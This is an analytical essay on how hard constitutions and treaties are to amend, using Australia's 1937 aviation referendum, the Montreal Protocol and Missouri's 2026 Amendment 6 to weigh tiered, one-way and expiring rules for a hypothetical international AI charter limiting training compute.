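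The state premiers agreed to transfer the missing power. Parliament passed an Air Navigation Act in 1920 expecting them to do so, according to the Australian Constitution Centre's *Aviation* (2023). But only Tasmania's transfer took effect. Victoria, Queensland and South Australia passed laws but never brought them into force, and the other two states passed none.

In September 1934 the pilot Henry Goya Henry flew near Sydney's Mascot aerodrome during a 14-day suspension of his licence. A magistrate convicted him, and he appealed. The High Court of Australia, in *The King against Burgess; Ex parte Henry* (1936), ruled that Parliament had no general control over civil aviation. Parliament could authorise regulations to carry out the Paris Convention, but the existing ones, which had been in force for 15 years, differed too much from the convention to be valid.

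The government then asked voters to give Parliament power over "air navigation and aircraft". A newspaper article from the time, in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, warned that referendums were slow, expensive and uncertain even in the best circumstances. But Australians voted on 6 March 1937, less than four months after the ruling.

The leaders of the main federal parties and the premiers of the three largest states supported the change. The premiers of the three smallest states opposed it, along with the Labor opposition in New South Wales. MoAD's *1937*, a page from the Museum of Australian Democracy, quotes the official No case, which warned that a Yes vote would wreck the state railways and bankrupt country towns. Voters had invested more than £311 million in those railways through their state governments. Although the argument had little to do with who should license pilots, it gave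 people a reason to fear the change.

The proposal won 53.6 per cent of the national vote but only two states, Victoria and Queensland. It would have passed if 5,102 voters in Western Australia and 12,952 in Tasmania had switched from No to Yes. Together, those voters cast about one in every 200 valid votes.

Railway opposition may explain part of the result. According to Heritage of the Air's *Safety*, some newspapers reported that the only serious opposition came from railway interests, particularly in New South Wales and Western Australia. But the Yes vote was above 47 per cent in both those states and only about 40 per cent in South Australia and Tasmania.

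### What the failed vote cost

Governments found other ways to make most of the change.

| Step | Time after the referendum |
| --- | --- |
| Federal and state ministers agree on matching state laws | About a month |
| New South Wales passes its law | 19 months |
| High Court upholds national flight rules under the treaty power | 26 months |
| High Court upholds national safety licensing of airlines within a state | About 28 years |

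Richardson's *Aviation Law in Australia* (1965) lists 1937 Acts from four states, including South Australia's *Air Navigation Act 1937*. New South Wales was slower to legislate, and Henry again exposed the gap when he flew low over Mascot in April 1938. The government had by then rewritten its regulations. The basic flight rules applied to everyone, but the rest did not cover a pilot who never left the state. In *The King against Poole and Another; Ex parte Henry [No. 2]* (1939), the High Court upheld the rule against low flying as a way of carrying out the Paris Convention.

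The treaty power still didn't give the national government full control. In 1964 New South Wales cancelled an airline's licence to fly between Sydney and Dubbo and tried to give the route to a competitor. The national aviation authority had licensed the first airline and would not license the second. In *Airlines of New South Wales Pty Limited v. New South Wales*, Armstrong (1965) explains that the High Court let the national government license airlines within a state on safety grounds, mainly because air traffic had grown so much since 1936. But the state could still decide who flew the route, so the deadlock continued.

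The failed referendum led to court cases, delay and incomplete powers, but there is little sign that it led to deaths. An Australian correspondent for the British magazine *Flight* reported that the prime minister had called the result "absolute chaos". Eighteen people died the next year when an airliner hit Mount Dandenong in fog, but Heritage of the Air does not connect the crash with the gap in the law.

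A successful referendum might not have settled everything either. Richardson thought the words "air navigation and aircraft" had proved too narrow, and in 1959 a parliamentary committee recommended asking for power over "aviation", but Parliament never put that to the voters. An AI charter could also prove too narrow if it described the technology in the terms used when it was written.

The matching laws needed the agreement of all six state parliaments, which looks harder than getting majorities in four states. They probably succeeded because a state could later repeal its own law but could not take back a power transferred by a constitutional amendment. Members of an AI charter could also pass matching national laws after a failed amendment, though a developer could move to whichever country acted last.

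### What studies of many constitutions find

Political scientists have tried to measure how far strict rules prevent change. Donald Lutz's *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (1994) compared the constitutions of the 50 American states and 32 countries. Lutz divided the number of amendments to each constitution by its age. He then used the states' experience to estimate how much difficulty each step, such as a two-thirds vote or a referendum, added, and summed these estimates for each country's procedure.

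| Country | Difficulty score | Amendments per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 5.10 | 0.13 |
| Switzerland | 4.75 | 0.78 |
| Australia | 4.65 | 0.09 |

Lutz found that constitutions with harder amendment procedures tended to have fewer amendments, and that longer constitutions had more. Switzerland and Australia both require a double majority and have almost the same difficulty score, but the Swiss amended their constitution nearly nine times as often.

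The scores are open to dispute. The difficulty of a step in Ohio may be a poor guide to its difficulty in Switzerland, where voters are used to frequent referendums. A rule that needs two-thirds of a legislature is also easy to meet when one party holds three-quarters of the seats.

Tom Ginsburg and James Melton (2015), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, found that the leading measures of how hard constitutions are to amend often give conflicting results. They proposed that "amendment culture", people's general willingness to change their country's constitution, matters more than the formal procedure. They measured it by how often a country had amended its previous constitution, and found that this predicted the current constitution's amendment rate better than the difficulty scores did.

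Their measure, the past amendment rate, can also reflect more than culture, because a country may copy its amendment rule from one constitution to the next or keep the same dominant party. It can't be used for a country on its first constitution, such as Australia, or for a new AI charter. Tsebelis, who defends the importance of formal rules, argues that a strict rule keeps amendments rare while a lenient one only makes them possible, so some countries with lenient rules will also have few amendments. Japan's constitution, for example, went more than 70 years without one.

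A constitution that can't change may not last. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton estimated that a typical constitution written since 1789 lasts about 19 years. Those that were easier to amend tended to survive longer, as did more detailed ones and those that involved more groups in the drafting. This is a correlation, and peaceful countries may be better at both amending their constitutions and keeping them. But the reasoning also applies to AI treaties. A country that can't get an outdated rule changed may leave, and the rule then no longer protects anyone from that country's developers.

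### Separating the core from the details

Tiered amendment protects core rules with a high threshold and leaves technical details to an easier procedure. New South Wales' *Air Navigation Act* (1938) similarly applied the national regulations "as in force from time to time", so the national government could update a rule about landing lights without going back to the state's parliament.

Two draft treaties on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, use this approach. One accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Article XIV of this treaty would let its technical secretariat change "specific definitions and implementation methods" with a majority vote of the Executive Council. Changing an article's purpose or the voting procedures would require a formal amendment. A third of the parties would have to support considering the amendment, and every party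 would have to accept it. If the Executive Council recommended the amendment, it would pass unless a party rejected it within 90 days.

That last provision stops a slow or indifferent government from blocking a change by doing nothing. But a company that liked the old text could still block the change by persuading just one government to object. The core of this treaty would therefore be harder to change than under a double majority.

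The other draft, by Scher and colleagues, would let the parties change the computing thresholds after the agreement takes effect. Only the United States and China would sit on the agreement's council at first, so a change would need both governments to agree and could then happen within days.

The European Union already has a tier of this kind. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The Commission can change that number unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months.

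The obvious objection to tiers is that companies will try to exploit the boundary between them. Suppose a treaty's core bans training above 10²⁴ operations, and a technical body defines "training". A developer may spend a tenth of its computing on the first stage of training and the rest on later stages that improve the model's reasoning. If the body decides that only the first stage counts, the developer can use ten times as much computing as before, without any change to the core limit or a vote on an amendment.

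Article XIV is meant to prevent this by requiring an amendment for "fundamental" revisions to an article's purpose, but it doesn't name anyone to decide what is fundamental. A numerical limit would be harder to argue about. For example, the charter could let the technical body change a definition only if the total computing available to developers rose by no more than 10 per cent.

### How the ozone treaty tightens its limits

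The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is a well-known example of a treaty with tiers. The parties first agreed to halve their use of CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and aerosols, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they decided to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 developed countries moved their deadline to 1996.

They could act this fast because the Protocol treats a stricter timetable for a chemical already on its list as an "adjustment". The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they can't, an adjustment needs two-thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed ones. It normally takes effect six months after formal notice and binds every party, including any that voted against it.

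This is a double majority with a higher overall threshold, and it has not prevented rapid change. The original rule was based on consumption instead of groups. It required the two-thirds in favour to account for at least half of the parties' use of the chemicals, which gave the heaviest users more power. The parties replaced that test in 1990, when they were trying to persuade large developing countries to join.

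The record is limited evidence about the voting rule, because the parties have always agreed on adjustments by consensus. They also had advantages that the parties to an AI charter might lack. A few companies made most CFCs, and some expected to profit from selling substitutes. A company whose main product is a powerful AI model would have less reason to welcome a limit on it.

Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol's list takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with HFCs, which don't damage the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. Countries first proposed adding HFCs in 2009, agreed to it in Kigali in 2016 and brought the amendment into force in 2019. The United States ratified it in 2022. The fast procedure worked for dangers the drafters already knew about, but bringing a new one under the treaty took ten years.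 For AI, the easier tier would need to cover new kinds of dangerous systems as well as revised thresholds for known ones.

### A training limit that goes out of date

Suppose six countries adopt an AI charter that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Better algorithms then cut the computing needed to reach a given capability by two-thirds each year. After one year, a developer can stay within the limit and build a model that would originally have taken 3 × 10²⁴ operations. To keep the same protection, the members would have to lower the limit to about a third of its original level.

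Under a pure double majority, the members must draft the new number, campaign for it and hold votes in all six countries. Suppose this takes two years. If 55 per cent of voters support the change and the smaller members are more reluctant, as in Australia, it has a 73 per cent chance of passing under the voting model used earlier, and if it fails, the members start again.

Under a tiered design, changing the ban itself requires a double majority, while a technical body proposes a new number every six months for a council to approve.

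| Design | Wait for a new limit | Original computing needed for a model at the old limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tiered, council approves | 6 months | 1.7 times the limit |
| Double majority, first vote passes | 2 years | 9 times the limit |
| Double majority, second vote passes | 4 years | 81 times the limit |

The average wait under the double majority is 2.7 years if every attempt has the same chance. After one failed vote, members face a model problem 81 times as large as the one they meant to prevent. This is equivalent to about 8 × 10²⁵ operations with the original methods, or eight times the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. Even when a vote succeeds, the number it sets starts going out of date immediately.

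The members could avoid some of this by entrenching a formula that cuts the limit to a third of its previous level each year without a vote. But if algorithms improved only twofold a year, the limit would be about five times stricter than intended after four years, and correcting it would take a double majority.

The tiered design has the opposite weakness, because a developer that wants the limit raised to 10²⁵ needs to persuade only the technical body and most of the council. The charter could let these two bodies lower the limit freely but at most double it in any one year. Four years of doubling would still raise it sixteenfold, so the charter would also need a fixed ceiling that only a double majority could lift.

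### Making rules easier to tighten than to loosen

A one-way rule is an amendment rule that makes a safety rule easier to tighten than to loosen. The Montreal Protocol contains a simple version, since any party may adopt stricter measures than the treaty requires. A charter could go further by letting one majority tighten a rule for everyone but requiring two majorities to loosen it.

Missouri voters adopted a related protection, Amendment 6, in November 2026, three months after rejecting the proposal to require citizens' amendments to win every congressional district. Blanke (2026) reports in *Missouri voters approve Amendment 6* that it passed by 1,251,555 votes to 835,585. If legislators want to change a measure that citizens proposed and passed, 80 per cent of each chamber must now support the change, and voters must then approve it statewide.

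Missouri voters made it harder for lawmakers to overturn citizen-led initiatives in large part because of how the legislature had behaved. *Missouri Voters Just Made It Much Harder for Lawmakers to Overturn Citizen-Led Initiatives* (Kohler, 2026) describes years of frustration with Republican legislators who resisted or reversed what voters had approved. In 2025, for example, they repealed paid sick leave, which they could do by ordinary law. Ballotpedia's *Missouri voters to decide amendment requiring voter approval for certain legislative changes* (2026) notes that Missouri was one of 11 states with no limits on legislative changes to voter-approved laws, and that no other state requires both a legislative supermajority and a public vote.

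The new threshold is 131 of the 163 House members and 28 of the 34 senators, according to Keller (2026), in *Missouri vote on initiative protections now before the state Supreme Court*. Seven senators can block a change. Republicans won 111 House seats in 2024 and held 24 in the Senate, so even with those large majorities they would have needed 20 Democrats in the House and four in the Senate.

The measure also protects itself by barring legislators from proposing anything that would weaken citizens' power to make laws. Under that rule, they could not have put the August proposal on the ballot, according to KRCU's *Missouri Supreme Court puts Respect Missouri Voters plan on November ballot* (2026). Kathleen Hunker of the state attorney general's office told the court that the amendment was "profoundly anti-democratic" because it insulated itself from reconsideration. That objection is too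 strong, because citizens can still collect signatures and change the amendment with a simple majority. *Missouri voters enact landmark direct democracy protections after GOP crackdown* (Stella, 2026) reports that the state's lieutenant governor expects a legal challenge.

Amendment 6's threshold depends on who proposes a change, not on which way the change goes, so it is not strictly a one-way rule. The Missouri House of Representatives' *House Joint Resolution No. 135*, a parallel proposal, defined changing a citizens' law as anything that would "modify, repeal, supersede, or undermine" any part of it. If the courts read Amendment 6 the same way, legislators would need 80 per cent to strengthen an AI safety law that citizens had passed, just as they would to weaken it.

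An AI company could also pay people to collect signatures for an initiative that loosened the law, and a simple majority of voters could pass it. If the company wrote a weak safety law and got voters to approve it, as Uber and its allies did with their employment law in California, legislators would struggle to improve it.

A true one-way rule would avoid some of these problems, but someone would have to decide whether each change tightens or loosens the charter. Suppose a charter replaced its computing limit with a test of whether a model can help design a biological weapon. The change would tighten the rules for a small but dangerous model and loosen them for a huge model that only predicts the weather. Requiring a double majority for any change that loosened something would block many useful replacements. But if a change needed only one majority whenever it tightened something, a company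 could get a major exemption through by attaching a minor restriction to it.

A tighter rule is also not always safer. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses half of that capacity, the 16 chips would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations but less than five months to reach 10²³. Lowering the training limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ without also reducing the number of unmonitored chips would therefore create a ban that people could easily break in secret, and most of the burden would fall on honest developers.

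One-way rules are most useful for changes with an obvious direction, such as a later deadline or a smaller fine. The EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk systems would have counted as loosening under almost any definition. For changes that mix loosening and tightening, it is probably better to vote on each part separately where possible and otherwise to require the higher threshold.

### Reviews and expiry dates

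A scheduled review makes members look at an outdated rule even when nobody powerful wants to. Under the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It*, members would hold a review conference every three years. By then, the training limit in the six-country example would allow models worth 27 times as much computing as at the start, so reviews would have to be much more frequent to replace a technical tier. The Montreal Protocol's parties must assess their control measures at least every four years, but they also meet annually and can adjust the limits at those meetings.

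A review can end without a decision. The parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty hold a review conference every five years, and the 2005, 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed final document. A government that prefers the existing rules can attend the month-long conference and refuse to agree to anything.

An expiry date puts more pressure on members, because the rule ends unless they renew it. But this helps anyone who wants it to end. The United States required chemical plants at high risk of a terrorist attack to protect themselves, under a programme whose legal authority was due to expire in July 2023. The House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator, Rand Paul, blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme lapsed.

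Combining an expiry date with a double majority would make this worse. In the earlier vote-buying model with two three-member chambers, safety groups with slightly more than $100 million could defend a permanent rule against a company with $300 million. If the rule expired unless both chambers renewed it, the groups would have to win both chambers, and they would need $300 million to overcome a company with $100 million.

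The members can change who benefits by choosing what happens when a rule expires. If the training limit fell to a tenth of its old level unless both majorities renewed it, companies would have to win both votes, so they would have a strong reason to negotiate a workable new limit before the deadline. But the power to block would pass to any group that preferred the stricter limit, including a country that wanted to hold back a rival's AI industry. If the stricter limit was too low for ordinary commercial models, some members might leave the charter.
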